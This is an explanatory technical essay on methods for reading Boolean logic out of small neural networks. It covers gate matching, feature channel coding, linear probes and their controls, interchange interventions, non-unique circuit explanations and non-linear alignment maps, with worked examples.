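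The test also picks the best of many candidates. On six bits there are 164 different functions of at most two inputs. On three bits there are only 38, few enough to work out the best match for each of the 256 possible truth tables:

| Best match | Number of truth tables |
|---|---|
| 8 of 8 rows | 38 |
| 7 of 8 | 112 |
| 6 of 8 | 88 |
| 5 of 8 | 16 |
| 4 of 8 | 2 |

A three-bit truth table filled in by coin flips has an average best match of 0.832 with a gate. (The two truth tables in the last row are parity and its negation.) ReLU units score higher than these random tables because their truth tables are simpler. With the same random weights and biases as before, an untrained first layer on three bits has an average best match of 0.961. This is not an estimate for Li and colleagues' tasks, whose longer truth tables are harder to match, but it shows that a score above 0.95 can arise without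 learning.

### A fairer test

The simplest repair is to put the threshold halfway between the unit's lowest and highest activations. The AND unit then has a threshold of 0.5, and the test recognises it as AND. Here are the parity networks under both rules, with an activation equal to the threshold counting as 1:

| Network | Exact hits, all-zero threshold | Exact hits, midpoint threshold | Best match, midpoint threshold |
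|---|---|---|---|
| LOOKUP | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.875 |
| COUNTING | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.792 |
| CHAIN | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.950 |

The midpoint results agree with what the units compute. CHAIN's first-layer units match x1 AND NOT x2, NOT x1 AND x2, and x3. Its second-layer units each depend on three first-layer units, so no two-input gate fits them exactly. No two-input gate exactly fits LOOKUP's units either, because each detects a full row.

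LOOKUP still has a best match of 0.875, but the constant FALSE gets the same score because it agrees with each of LOOKUP's units on seven of the eight rows. Researchers should therefore report how much a gate improves on the better of the two constants, which for LOOKUP is zero. They should also count constant units separately from exact hits, so that dead units aren't mistaken for gates.

One control for estimating how many of the remaining hits to expect by luck is then to shuffle each unit's bits among the rows, keeping the number of 1s the same, and search for a gate again. On three bits, an AND gate has two 1s in eight rows. Of the 28 ways to place them, 12 match some two-input gate exactly, so a shuffled AND unit is still a hit 43% of the time. On five bits, the AND of two inputs has eight 1s in 32 rows, and only 40 of about 10.5 million placements match a gate. An exact AND is therefore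 much stronger evidence on a five-bit task than on a three-bit task, where it is weak evidence.

ReLU units are more likely than random bits to match a gate because they are simple. Shuffling does not account for this, but running the test on untrained networks of the same sizes does. Training networks on shuffled truth tables would be a further control, since any gates found there could not reflect a rule in the original task.

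Networks whose gates are known would also be useful test cases. *Logic-Gated Time-Shared Feedforward Networks for Alternating Finite Automata* (2026) builds such networks by hand to simulate machines that read a string and accept it if one branch, or every branch, of their computation accepts. Each unit is an OR if its bias setting is about 0.5, and an AND if the setting is about 0.5 below the number of inputs. The paper checks every unit on every possible number of active inputs, and all of them match the intended gate. A good gate-matching test should identify which units are ORs and which are ANDs. The all-zero threshold would not distinguish them, because both kinds of unit are off when no input is active.

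### Reading gates from trained networks

In a trained network, the choice of threshold can change most of the labels. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained one-hidden-layer ReLU networks to compute the AND of every pair among 100 input bits, typically with three bits equal to 1 at a time. For any pair, v1 and v2, the hidden units fall into four groups by their weights on those two bits. Newgas worked out each group's approximate activations, ignoring the other 98 bits. The last two columns show the result of applying the two threshold rules to those values.

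| Group | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 | All-zero threshold | Midpoint threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 | TRUE | v1 OR v2 |
| B1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | NOT v2 | v1 AND NOT v2 |
| B2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | NOT v1 | NOT v1 AND v2 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | v1 NOR v2 | v1 NOR v2 |

Three of the four labels change, and neither rule produces an AND label, although AND is the only gate the network was trained to compute. Under the midpoint rule, group A's middle value falls exactly on the threshold, so a slightly higher threshold would change its label from OR to AND. Both labels would be perfect matches, and the activations alone give no reason to prefer one.

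Building the gates into the network avoids thresholds. Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, trained a 125-million-parameter language model in which some hidden units compute A × B and others compute A × (1 − B), where A and B are learned quantities between 0 and 1. These are soft versions of "A and B" and "A but not B", so each unit's gate is known before training starts.

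Even so, the label can be misleading. If B stays close to 1, for example, an AND unit that computes A × B nearly copies A. Oskin found that logic that depended on both inputs was concentrated in the first layer and declined as the language model trained. On a task that rewarded such logic, it instead emerged when the network abruptly began to generalise. A gate label is therefore more informative with a measure of how much each input affects the unit's output.

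### A matching gate may not be in use

Like the two-valued test, gate matching counts units that have no effect on the answer. If we added the unit ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) to COUNTING with an outgoing weight of zero, the midpoint test would find an AND gate that the network never uses. For the SBC, Li and colleagues plot one histogram of all decoded gates and another of only those on the path to the output. They don't restrict their MLP histogram to units that affect the output.

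A unit can also affect the answer in a way that its label doesn't describe. ReLU(a + b) takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2, so with a threshold of 0.5 it matches OR exactly. Now let the network's output be

ReLU(a + b) − 1

The output is −1, 0, 0 and 1 on the four rows, so the network computes AND after thresholding at 0.5. It relies on the difference between the unit's values of 1 and 2, which is lost if we label the unit OR. If we replaced the unit with a real OR gate, the output would never exceed 0, so the network would answer 0 on every row.

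Interventions can test whether a network uses a unit as a particular gate, but changing one unit at a time may not be enough, as with the tripled LOOKUP units. Oskin found that the language model used the features tracked by its most readable units, even though each unit was individually redundant.

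## Boolean logic spread over many neurons

The two-valued test and the gate-matching test each check one hidden unit, or neuron, at a time, so they can find a Boolean variable only if it has a unit to itself. In CHAIN, however, x1 XOR x2 is the sum of two units, and in the OR gates that Ghoukasian and Kratsios compile, the result is the difference between two units. People designed both networks, but Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, found something similar after ordinary training. Each AND was typically spread over several hidden units, which typically took part in several ANDs each.

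### Feature channel coding

Adler and colleagues call this arrangement feature channel coding. To compute x3 AND x6, for example, a network uses a set of hidden units called a code. Both inputs have positive weights to every unit in the code, and each unit computes the same AND, ReLU(x3 + x6 − 1). The next layer reads the result from the whole set.

Their introductory example is a layer that computes x3 AND x6, x2 AND x4, and x7 AND x9. In its weight matrix, each column holds the weights from one input. Columns 3 and 6 are identical, with 1s at units 4 and 10 and 0s everywhere else. The codes for the other two ANDs share unit 2. If we give each of those two codes one more unit of its own, say 5 and 8, the weights are:

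| Unit | x2 | x3 | x4 | x6 | x7 | x9 | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The shared unit causes interference, as its activations on four inputs show:

| Inputs equal to 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 | Unit 8 | Unit 10 | ANDs that are true |
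|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x3, x6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | x3 AND x6 |
| x2, x4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | x2 AND x4 |
| x2, x7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| x2, x7, x9 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | x7 AND x9 |

Suppose the next layer detects x2 AND x4 by checking whether the sum of units 2 and 5 exceeds 1.5. When x2 and x4 are 1, the sum is 2, so the layer correctly detects the AND. When x2 and x7 are 1, unit 2 is active although no AND is true, but the sum is 1, so the answer is still correct. When x2, x7 and x9 are 1, the sum is 2 and the layer wrongly detects x2 AND x4.

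Larger codes reduce this risk because each shared unit then makes up less of the total. Interference is also rarer when few inputs are 1. Accepting some interference lets a layer compute more ANDs than it has units. In earlier work, Adler and Shavit showed how to choose random codes that keep the noise low enough, and proved that n units can compute at most on the order of n²/log n ANDs of pairs.

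Unit 2 fails both single-unit tests. It takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, so it is not two-valued. With a threshold at the midpoint, 1.5, its bit is 1 when at least three of its four inputs are 1, and no two-input gate computes that function.

### Codes in a trained network

Adler and colleagues trained a network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden ReLU units and one output to compute an OR of eight ANDs, beginning (x3 AND x11) OR (x9 AND x13). Each input appears in exactly one AND. The 30,000 training examples each had between two and six 1s, and about half of them made the formula true.

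The raw weight matrix has no obvious structure. But when Adler and colleagues put the two columns of each AND side by side, and kept only the units with positive output weights, the two columns in every pair were nearly identical. The units with positive weights in both columns form the code. Here are three of the eight:

| AND | Units in its code |
|---|---|
| x3 AND x11 | 0, 4, 6, 10, 12, 15 |
| x9 AND x13 | 0, 6, 8, 14 |
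| x5 AND x12 | 6, 8, 9, 10, 15 |

Unit 6 belongs to all three. x3 and x4 come from different ANDs and share only units 0 and 4. If both are 1, they send the output a weaker signal than x3 and x11 do through their six shared units.

Units with negative output weights add to the contrast. Unit 3, for example, has positive weights on both x3 and x4, so that pair activates it and lowers the output. Its weights on x3 and x11 have opposite signs, so they largely cancel. Adler and colleagues call units like this negative witnesses because their activation is evidence that the formula is false.

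The network could have given each AND its own unit, since eight ANDs need only eight of its 16 units. Adler and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that solutions with shared units far outnumber those without, which makes gradient descent more likely to find a shared one.

They could also recover the formula from the first-layer weights alone. Their method takes the absolute value of every weight and matches each column with the column it correlates with most. Taking absolute values makes sense because a pair's weights have the same sign in the positive units but tend to have opposite signs in the negative witnesses. The method was almost always right when the network had enough training data to make few errors on new inputs. But it relies on knowing in advance that the formula is made of two-input ANDs with no input used twice.

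### More than chance

With 16 units and eight pairs, some signs would match by chance, so Adler and colleagues ran a larger experiment. They used networks with 32 inputs and a hidden layer of 16, 32 or 64 units. The formulas were ORs of 2 to 64 four-input ANDs, with ten random formulas at each setting. For every AND, they counted the units that had a positive output weight and positive weights on all four of the AND's inputs.

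Four random signs are all positive one time in 16. About half the hidden units had positive output weights, so in a layer of 64, chance would give about 32/16 = 2 matching units per AND. With four ANDs in the formula, the trained networks averaged 14.

The signs of the weights also changed when the logic did. When one of the four inputs in each AND was negated, the common pattern became three positive weights and a negative weight on the negated input. Four positive weights were then about as frequent as expected by chance.

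As the formulas grew, the codes shrank, and errors began to build up when the number of ANDs reached roughly the number of hidden units. Adler and colleagues explain this by counting the available positive weights. With j hidden units and ℓ inputs, about j/2 units have positive output weights, and each has about ℓ/2 positive input weights. That makes jℓ/4 positive weights in total. Each match uses four of them, so k ANDs can have about

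jℓ/(16k)

matching units each. With 32 inputs, 32 hidden units and 32 ANDs, the formula gives 2, almost exactly what they observed. Errors appeared when the average fell below about 1.5 to 2, and they found no sign of the networks switching to another method.

The formula fits well but cannot be a strict limit. It assumes that different ANDs rarely use the same positive weight, yet with 32 inputs and 32 four-input ANDs, each input appears in four ANDs on average. With 32 inputs and more than 64 ANDs, the formula predicts fewer matches than random signs would produce. The experiment measured codes and errors without altering either, so it doesn't prove that lost codes caused the errors.

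### Other formulas, and the limits

On an AND of ORs, Adler and colleagues expected the hidden layer to compute the ORs and the output to combine them. Instead, most hidden units had negative output weights and detected pairs of inputs that were both 0. The network had learned

NOT ((NOT x3 AND NOT x11) OR (NOT x9 AND NOT x12) OR …)

which has the same truth table as (x3 OR x11) AND (x9 OR x12) AND … . So even someone who knows the formula that generated a task cannot assume that a trained network follows it step by step.

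Another task was to decide whether a string of 128 bits contains four 1s in a row. Each possible run of four had a code of 12.77 units on average, and two codes overlapped in 2.35 units on average. To test how much the codes explain, Adler and colleagues built a detector that used only the codes and the activations of units with positive output weights. It wrongly reported a run in 6.8% of the inputs without one and missed 7.7% of the inputs with one. The full network's error rates were 0.7% and 1.7%, so the codes captured most of its behaviour. The detector also located every run correctly in 83% of the inputs, although the training labels only marked whether a run was present.

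Nearly all of this evidence comes from networks with one hidden layer. For deeper networks, Adler and colleagues propose working out each layer's codes in turn. They show that this works when a known, fixed matrix scrambles the inputs before the first layer, but they describe inferring later layers' features as an open problem.

The training inputs were also unusual in having between two and six 1s. Only 14,876 of the 65,536 rows on 16 bits (23%) do. A network trained on the whole truth table, like the MLPs that Li and colleagues matched to the SBC, also gets many rows with more 1s, where interference is greater, so it may learn different codes or none.

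### Linear probes

Sign patterns are useful when a researcher already knows which inputs belong together. A linear probe can look for a variable without any assumption about which units carry it. To train one, a researcher

1. runs the network on many inputs and records the activations h(x) of one layer,
2. chooses a quantity q(x) that is 0 or 1 for each input, such as x1 XOR x2, and
3. fits weights w and a constant c so that w·h(x) + c is positive when q(x) is 1 and negative when it is 0.

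Training a linear probe leaves the network's own weights fixed. Neuroscientists used such linear decoders on brain recordings before machine-learning researchers adopted them, as *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) recounts. Spanioli and David (2026), in *GATEWATCH*, discuss using probes to monitor language models, which takes little extra compute because the model already computes the activations.

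If a linear probe succeeds, the layer contains enough information to determine the quantity, in a form that a single unit in the next layer could extract with a weighted sum and a threshold. For the three parity networks, we can work out by hand which quantities a linear probe could read correctly on all eight rows:

| Quantity | LOOKUP | COUNTING | CHAIN, first layer | CHAIN, second layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
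| x1 XOR x2 | no | no | yes | no |
| At least two inputs are 1 | no | yes | no | no |
| The input is 100 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Parity | yes | yes | no | yes |

The two-valued test gave LOOKUP and CHAIN the same perfect score, whereas here all three networks have different profiles.

Most of the failures in the table would remain with any kind of probe, because two rows with different correct answers produce the same activations. The one exception is parity in CHAIN's first layer. That layer contains x3 and x1 XOR x2, whose XOR is the parity, but a linear classifier cannot compute the XOR of two bits. A probe with its own hidden layer could, but it would then be computing the network's last step itself, which is why researchers often prefer linear probes.

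### When a probe can fit anything

These results are informative because the layers are narrow. In a wide enough layer, even a linear probe can succeed on every possible quantity.

A truth table on six bits has 64 rows. Put the activations of a layer with 64 units into a 64 × 64 matrix H, with one row per input and one column per unit, and let y be the list of 64 labels that the probe should produce. The probe needs weights w such that

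Hw = y

If no unit's activations are a weighted sum of the others', H has an inverse, and w = H⁻¹y solves Hw = y for any labels y. The probe can therefore fit all 2^64 (about 1.8 × 10^19) ways to label the rows, including random labels. The same argument holds for 2^B units on B bits.

A lookup layer is a simple example of this. If it has one unit for each of the 64 rows, H is the identity matrix and the probe's weights are the labels. A probe for x1 XOR x2 gives a weight of 1 to the 32 units whose rows have x1 ≠ x2. It is always right, although no part of the network combines those two bits separately from the other bits.

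A wide enough layer of ReLU units with random weights also gives the same freedom without training. It needs somewhat more than 64 units because dead units contribute nothing, and units that are positive on every row add only weighted sums of the input bits and a constant.

In practice a probe has to get only the sign right, which takes fewer units. A standard result called Cover's function-counting theorem gives the share of labellings that a linear probe with a constant can fit when the activations are in general position, meaning that they have no special alignments. For other activations the share is at most this large. With 64 rows, it is:

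| Hidden units | Share of all labellings that a linear probe can fit |
|---|---|
| 16 | 0.006% |
| 24 | 3.8% |
| 31 | 50% |
| 40 | 98.9% |
| 63 | 100% |

The share therefore depends heavily on the number of input bits. With ten hidden units, it is 94% on four bits but only 3.5% on five. Li and colleagues don't report how many bits their tasks had, so readers can't tell whether a perfect probe on one of their MLPs would be surprising.

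### Controls for probes

One safeguard is to train the probe on some of the rows and test it on the rest. In the lookup layer, each withheld row activates only its own unit, whose probe weight was never trained. If the weights start at zero, the probe gives the same answer on every withheld row, so it gets x1 XOR x2 right on about half of them. In a layer like CHAIN's first, a probe that adds the two relevant units would get all of them right.

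Testing a probe on withheld rows doesn't rule out every false alarm, because even a random layer can preserve much of its input in a usable form. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows this with BERT, a language model. After all of BERT's weights were randomised, a simple probe could still predict better than chance whether held-out film reviews were positive or negative. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard brain-scan analysis found apparent responses to social situations in a dead salmon. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network and counting only the difference between the two results as a finding. For probes, this removed some false discoveries and made many other effects much smaller.

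Sparse autoencoders have the same problem as probes. They re-express a layer's activations using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Another language model describes each feature, and a score measures how well the description predicts where the feature is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that trained and randomised versions of language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters often had similar scores. But in the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in the randomised models they mostly still responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may pass on structure already in the text. Similarly, a random layer in a Boolean network passes on information about its input bits.

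An older safeguard changes the labels instead of the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worried that a probe might learn a task by itself, with little help from the representation. In their control task for parts of speech, every word in the vocabulary gets a random label, which it keeps wherever it occurs. The quantity of interest is then

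selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that can memorise arbitrary labels will do well on both the real task and the control task, so it will have low selectivity. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small MLPs at similar accuracy on part-of-speech tagging.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it has one label everywhere, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task, although other tests suggested that it was very selective. The paper questions the assumption that a control score is due to the probe alone. That assumption is false for the six-bit lookup layer,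 because the layer has already separated every row, which is what a probe needs to memorise labels.

Applying the idea to a truth table takes care because each row occurs only once. If every row gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of withheld rows. A random function of a few input bits would be a better control because its values repeat across rows.

Researchers also need to control for quantities that correlate with the one they are probing for. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether a hidden state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will produce the right answer when patched into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among states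 at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat this control, by 0.26 to 0.28 on average for the two models, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In a Boolean network, the answer has the same role as position. Consider (a AND b) OR c, which equals c on every row except 110. Any network that computes this function correctly makes the answer available in its last hidden layer, so a probe for c can reach 7/8 accuracy there by reading only the answer. Shuffling the values of c among rows with the same answer would reveal this, because the probe would still score 7/8 and its selectivity would be zero.

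### Information present and information used

Even a probe that passes all these controls shows only that the information is present. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) calls linear readouts largely descriptive and notes that they don't explain why information in a deep nonlinear network can be read linearly at all.

The blend of LOOKUP and COUNTING shows that a hidden layer can contain information the network doesn't use. At t = 1, the network computes parity by counting alone, but a probe on its hidden layer can still detect with perfect accuracy whether the input is 100, because the LOOKUP units are still there. Deleting those units wouldn't change any of the network's answers.

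*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* classes this kind of error as a mismatch between what a researcher measures and what they claim. Comparing the network with a randomised one does not always correct the error, because training can also leave information that no later unit uses. To find out whether a network uses a variable, a researcher has to change the variable and see whether the output changes.

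### Probing the matched MLPs

Li and colleagues cite work on probes as a guide for their definition of a two-valued unit, but they test each unit separately. They report no linear probes on their MLPs, and no later study is known to have run any on those networks.

Such probes could detect at least three kinds of logic that the single-unit tests miss: an AND encoded jointly by several units, an approximate gate such as ReLU(a + b + 0.01c − 1), and bits that exist only as differences between units, such as "at least one input is 1" in COUNTING.

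The experiment would take little compute, since the networks have a few hundred parameters and researchers can list every input. For each task, they could probe every hidden layer for the intermediate values in the task's formula, test the probes on withheld rows, and repeat the procedure on untrained MLPs of the same size. They should also probe for the other gates on each pair of inputs, because the AND-of-ORs network shows that the formula is only one source of candidate variables. If the probes recovered these variables more accurately from the trained MLPs than from the untrained ones, and the answer alone could not explain the difference, a low share of two-valued units would no longer be a reason to think that the MLPs lack Boolean variables. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because a linear probe can miss a variable that a layer encodes nonlinearly, as with parity in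 CHAIN's first layer.

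## Interventions and the problem of many valid explanations

An interchange intervention changes a variable inside a network by replacing activations from one run with those from another. The researcher runs the network on one input, the donor, and records the activations of chosen units. They then run it on a second input, the base, overwrite those units with the recorded values, and let the later layers finish the computation. Geiger and colleagues note that the technique is also called activation patching or resampling ablation.

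To know what answer to expect, the researcher makes the same change in a proposed algorithm. For three-bit parity, the algorithm could be

v = x1 XOR x2

answer = v XOR x3

In this example, the base input is 001 and the donor input is 100. On the base, v is 0 and the answer is 1. The donor has v = 1, and putting that value into the base run changes the answer to 1 XOR 1 = 0. If some set of units carries v, overwriting those units with their values from the donor run should also change the network's answer from 1 to 0.

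Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base–donor pairs on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer after the swap. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) explain in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* that borrowing a value is better than choosing a number by hand, because the donor input and the algorithm together determine what the borrowed value means. Three-bit inputs give only 64 pairs, so we can compute IIA exactly. Swapping no units scores 50%, because the base and donor have the same v in half of the pairs.

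### The parity networks under interchange

In CHAIN, the first-layer units a and b add up to x1 XOR x2, and the rest of the network computes the distance between a + b and x3. Swapping a and b together therefore gives the right answer on all 64 pairs. Swapping a alone is right on 65.6% of them, because a detects only when the first two bits are 10 and misses 01.

LOOKUP and COUNTING fail for every set of units, because their hidden activations do not determine x1 XOR x2. In LOOKUP, all four units are 0 on the base 000 and on the donors 101 and 011, so the network still outputs 0 after any swap between these runs. But both donors have v = 1, so the algorithm outputs 1 after the swap.

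In COUNTING, the donors 101 and 110 produce identical activations, so borrowing from either has the same effect on the network. But v is 1 on 101 and 0 on 110, so the algorithm gives opposite answers for the two donors. The network therefore disagrees with the algorithm on one of them, whatever the base.

| Network | Best set of units to swap | IIA for x1 XOR x2 | Upper limit for any change to the hidden layer |
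|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIN | a and b | 100% | 100% |
| LOOKUP | the units for 100 and 010 | 56.3% | 62.5% |
| COUNTING | ReLU(s) | 56.3% | 62.5% |

The limits in the last column hold because the answer after a swap can depend on the base and the donor only through their hidden activations. LOOKUP gives four of the eight inputs the same activations, and COUNTING gives inputs with equal counts the same activations. Even with the best answer for every combination of activations, either network would still get 24 of the 64 pairs wrong.

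The test also distinguishes between possible algorithms for a single network. Parity equals x1 XOR (x2 XOR x3), so an algorithm could start with x2 XOR x3. CHAIN does not, since its first layer has the same activations on 000 and 110, where x2 XOR x3 takes different values.

### Partial scores and trivial algorithms

One algorithm passes in all three networks. It computes the parity of all three bits in one step, stores it in v, and copies v to the output. Swapping in the donor's whole last hidden layer always gives the donor's parity, as the algorithm requires. Pîslar and colleagues call this the trivial model, because it fits any network that solves the task and doesn't specify how the network solves it. A high IIA is therefore informative only if the algorithm has internal structure that could have failed the test.

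They measured this trade-off in GPT-2 small, an early language model, after training it to evaluate logical expressions perfectly. Each expression joins two truth values with AND or OR and may negate either value or the whole expression, so there are 64 possible inputs. One candidate algorithm evaluates the expression from the inside out. Another starts by moving the outer NOT inwards using De Morgan's laws, which turn NOT (NOT X AND Y) into X OR NOT Y.

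In the cases that Pîslar and colleagues highlight, no single variable covered more than half of the inputs in layer 10 when every swap had to succeed. Using different variables for different inputs raised coverage to 75% in one case and 88% in another. When only 80% of the swaps had to succeed, every hypothesis covered all the inputs. Competing accounts of the same layer can therefore all pass a loose standard. Pîslar and colleagues doubt that a 70% success rate means the algorithm is "mostly right", since it could still be completely misleading.

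### Many perfect subnetworks

Even a strict standard may leave several explanations standing. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely, and Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in a similar sense. They trained MLPs on Boolean functions and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation. They tested two strategies:

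- "Where-then-what" looks for a subnetwork that gives the right answers by itself, then interprets it as an algorithm.
- "What-then-where" starts from an algorithm, then looks for activations that carry its variables.

Neither strategy led to a unique explanation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) summarises the results as several subnetworks with zero error, several interpretations of each subnetwork, and several algorithms that passed the causal test in the same network. One algorithm could also match different places in a network. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with network size.

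The networks had to be tiny to keep the search feasible. With two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output, an MLP has 18 connections, and there are 2^18 = 262,144 ways to keep or delete them. Adding one unit to each hidden layer raises this to about 268 million.

A network for two-bit XOR with four hidden units is enough to show how the explanations multiply. Let

p = ReLU(x1 − x2), q = ReLU(x2 − x1), r = ReLU(x1 + x2), t = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

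and let the output be p + q + r − 2t, with the usual threshold at 0.5.

| x1 x2 | p | q | r | t | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If we delete r and t, the remaining units, p and q, compare the two bits, and the network still gets every answer right. If we instead delete p and q, then r and t count the 1s, and every answer is still right. Of the 16 possible sets of hidden units, six compute XOR perfectly. Choosing the smallest set doesn't give a single explanation, because {p, q} and {r, t} each have two units and share none.

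Each of these pairs also has more than one interpretation. In {p, q}, the two units are never both 1, so the truth table doesn't determine whether the output combines them with OR or XOR. An interchange intervention can set both to 1 by running that subnetwork on the base input 01 with the value of p from the donor input 10. The output is then 2, which fits OR and rules out XOR. So interventions eliminate some explanations that agree on every ordinary run.

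They also expose a problem with judging subnetworks in isolation. Suppose we replace the values of p and q in the full network with the donor's, to test whether these units carry the answer. Units r and t still hold the base's answer, so the output is 1 whenever either the base or the donor has XOR 1. This is wrong for 4 of the 16 pairs of base and donor inputs, giving an IIA of 75%. Swapping r and t instead gives the same result. Either pair of units can compute XOR alone, but neither controls the full network's answer, and the IIA reaches 100% only when all four units are swapped.

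### Redundant copies and different methods

The four-unit network has two perfect subnetworks that use different methods. Often the surplus is less interesting. Suppose a network contains k copies of p and k copies of q, all with an outgoing weight of 1, and nothing else. A set of units computes XOR if it includes at least one copy of each, so there are (2^k − 1)² perfect sets:

| Hidden units | Perfect sets of units | Smallest perfect sets |
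|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 9 | 4 |
| 6 | 49 | 9 |
| 8 | 225 | 16 |

All 225 sets in the widest network compare the bits in the same way. Extra width alone can therefore produce many subnetworks without any new algorithm.

The follow-up *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* also found that widening the hidden layers of small MLPs trained on Boolean tasks led to significantly more equivalent subnetworks. Uniqueness correlated only weakly with methods that encourage sparsity, such as L1 regularisation, which penalises the total size of the weights and pushes many towards zero. Task complexity, however, was a strong predictor. As tasks became simpler, networks collapsed to a single causal pathway, with increasingly many redundant subnetworks. This resembles the copies of p and q, where the number of subnetworks goes up while the number of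 methods stays at one.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports something similar for automated subnetwork searches. A search can return different subnetworks for different kinds of input even when those subnetworks are interchangeable. The differences make the network appear to have specialised parts, which the paper calls phantom specialisation.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) found subnetworks of language models that performed well on common benchmarks but had very little structure in common. It measured the overlap between two subnetworks by dividing the number of connections they share by the number that appear in either. It also found an explanation with only three connections, none of which was individually indispensable. The paper attributes this to superposition, in which a network represents many features along overlapping directions, similar to the overlapping codes that Adler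 and colleagues found in Boolean networks. Because the paper counts a subnetwork as valid even if its performance drops slightly, these matches are weaker than the perfect ones on a complete truth table.

### Trying to break the tie

Preferring small subnetworks requires a definition of "small", and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four. Its toy example is a network whose output is the XOR of five components. Suppose the components are

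v1 = x2, v2 = v3 = x1, v4 = v5 = x1 XOR x2

so that the whole network outputs x2. Of the 32 sets of components, eight also output x2. They show how the definitions come apart:

- {v1} is cardinally minimal, since no set with fewer components works.
- {v2, v4} is subset-minimal, since we cannot remove anything from it, but it is twice as large as {v1} and has nothing in common with it.
- {v1, v2, v3} is locally minimal, since removing any single component breaks it. Yet v2 and v3 cancel, so we can remove both at once.

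The weakest definition, quasi-minimality, requires only one indispensable component. Starting from the full network, a search that removes one component at a time would return all five components even though v1 alone is enough, because removing any one of the five changes the output.

Another approach is to test subnetworks on inputs outside the truth table. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a post on choosing between subnetworks, trained small MLPs on XOR and found several perfect subnetworks, as Méloux and colleagues had. Adding noise to the training inputs brought the network closer to the ideal boundary between 0 and 1, and its leading subnetworks then behaved alike even on unusual inputs, whereas without the noise they diverged. The divergence didn't show which subnetwork was best, because the one that best withstood noise was not the one that did best on inputs far from the training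 data. Swapping activations between runs separated the candidates more clearly, but subnetworks with the same units and different connections remained hard to tell apart.

### Matching any algorithm to almost any network

So far, each swap has involved whole units. If a network spreads a variable across a layer, the researcher can translate the activations into new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates, and translate back. The translation is called an alignment map, and it must be one-to-one so that it can be reversed. A widely used method, distributed alignment search, uses gradient descent to find a rotation for which the swaps give the answers the algorithm requires.

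A rotation is a linear map, but nothing in the basic definition of causal alignment requires linearity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as bit strings and texts are.
2. Every hidden layer gives different inputs different activations.
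3. From every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible answer.
4. The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own place in a suitable order, with at least one coordinate left over in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

LOOKUP, COUNTING and CHAIN all break the second condition, and the 62.5% limit shows that the condition matters. But it is easy to satisfy. We can add three hidden units to COUNTING that copy x1, x2 and x3, and give them outgoing weights of zero. The network still gets every answer by counting, but each input now has its own hidden state, and we can build an alignment map for x1 XOR x2 by hand.

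We let the map translate each hidden state into the value of v and a code number that identifies the input. We then replace the base's v with the donor's and keep the base's code. If the two values of v are the same, nothing changes. If they differ, the result is a combination that no real input produces, such as v = 1 with the code for 000. The map has to translate this combination back into activations, and we are free to choose which ones. In this example, we choose a state in which the copies are still 000, ReLU(s) is 1, and the other two counting units are 0. The network then outputs 1, as the algorithm does.

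There are eight such combinations, one for each input. For each combination, we set ReLU(s) to the opposite of the base's parity, set the other two counting units to 0 and leave the copies unchanged. IIA is now 100%, although the network never computes x1 XOR x2. The map computes it from the unused copies and then inserts the answer the algorithm requires.

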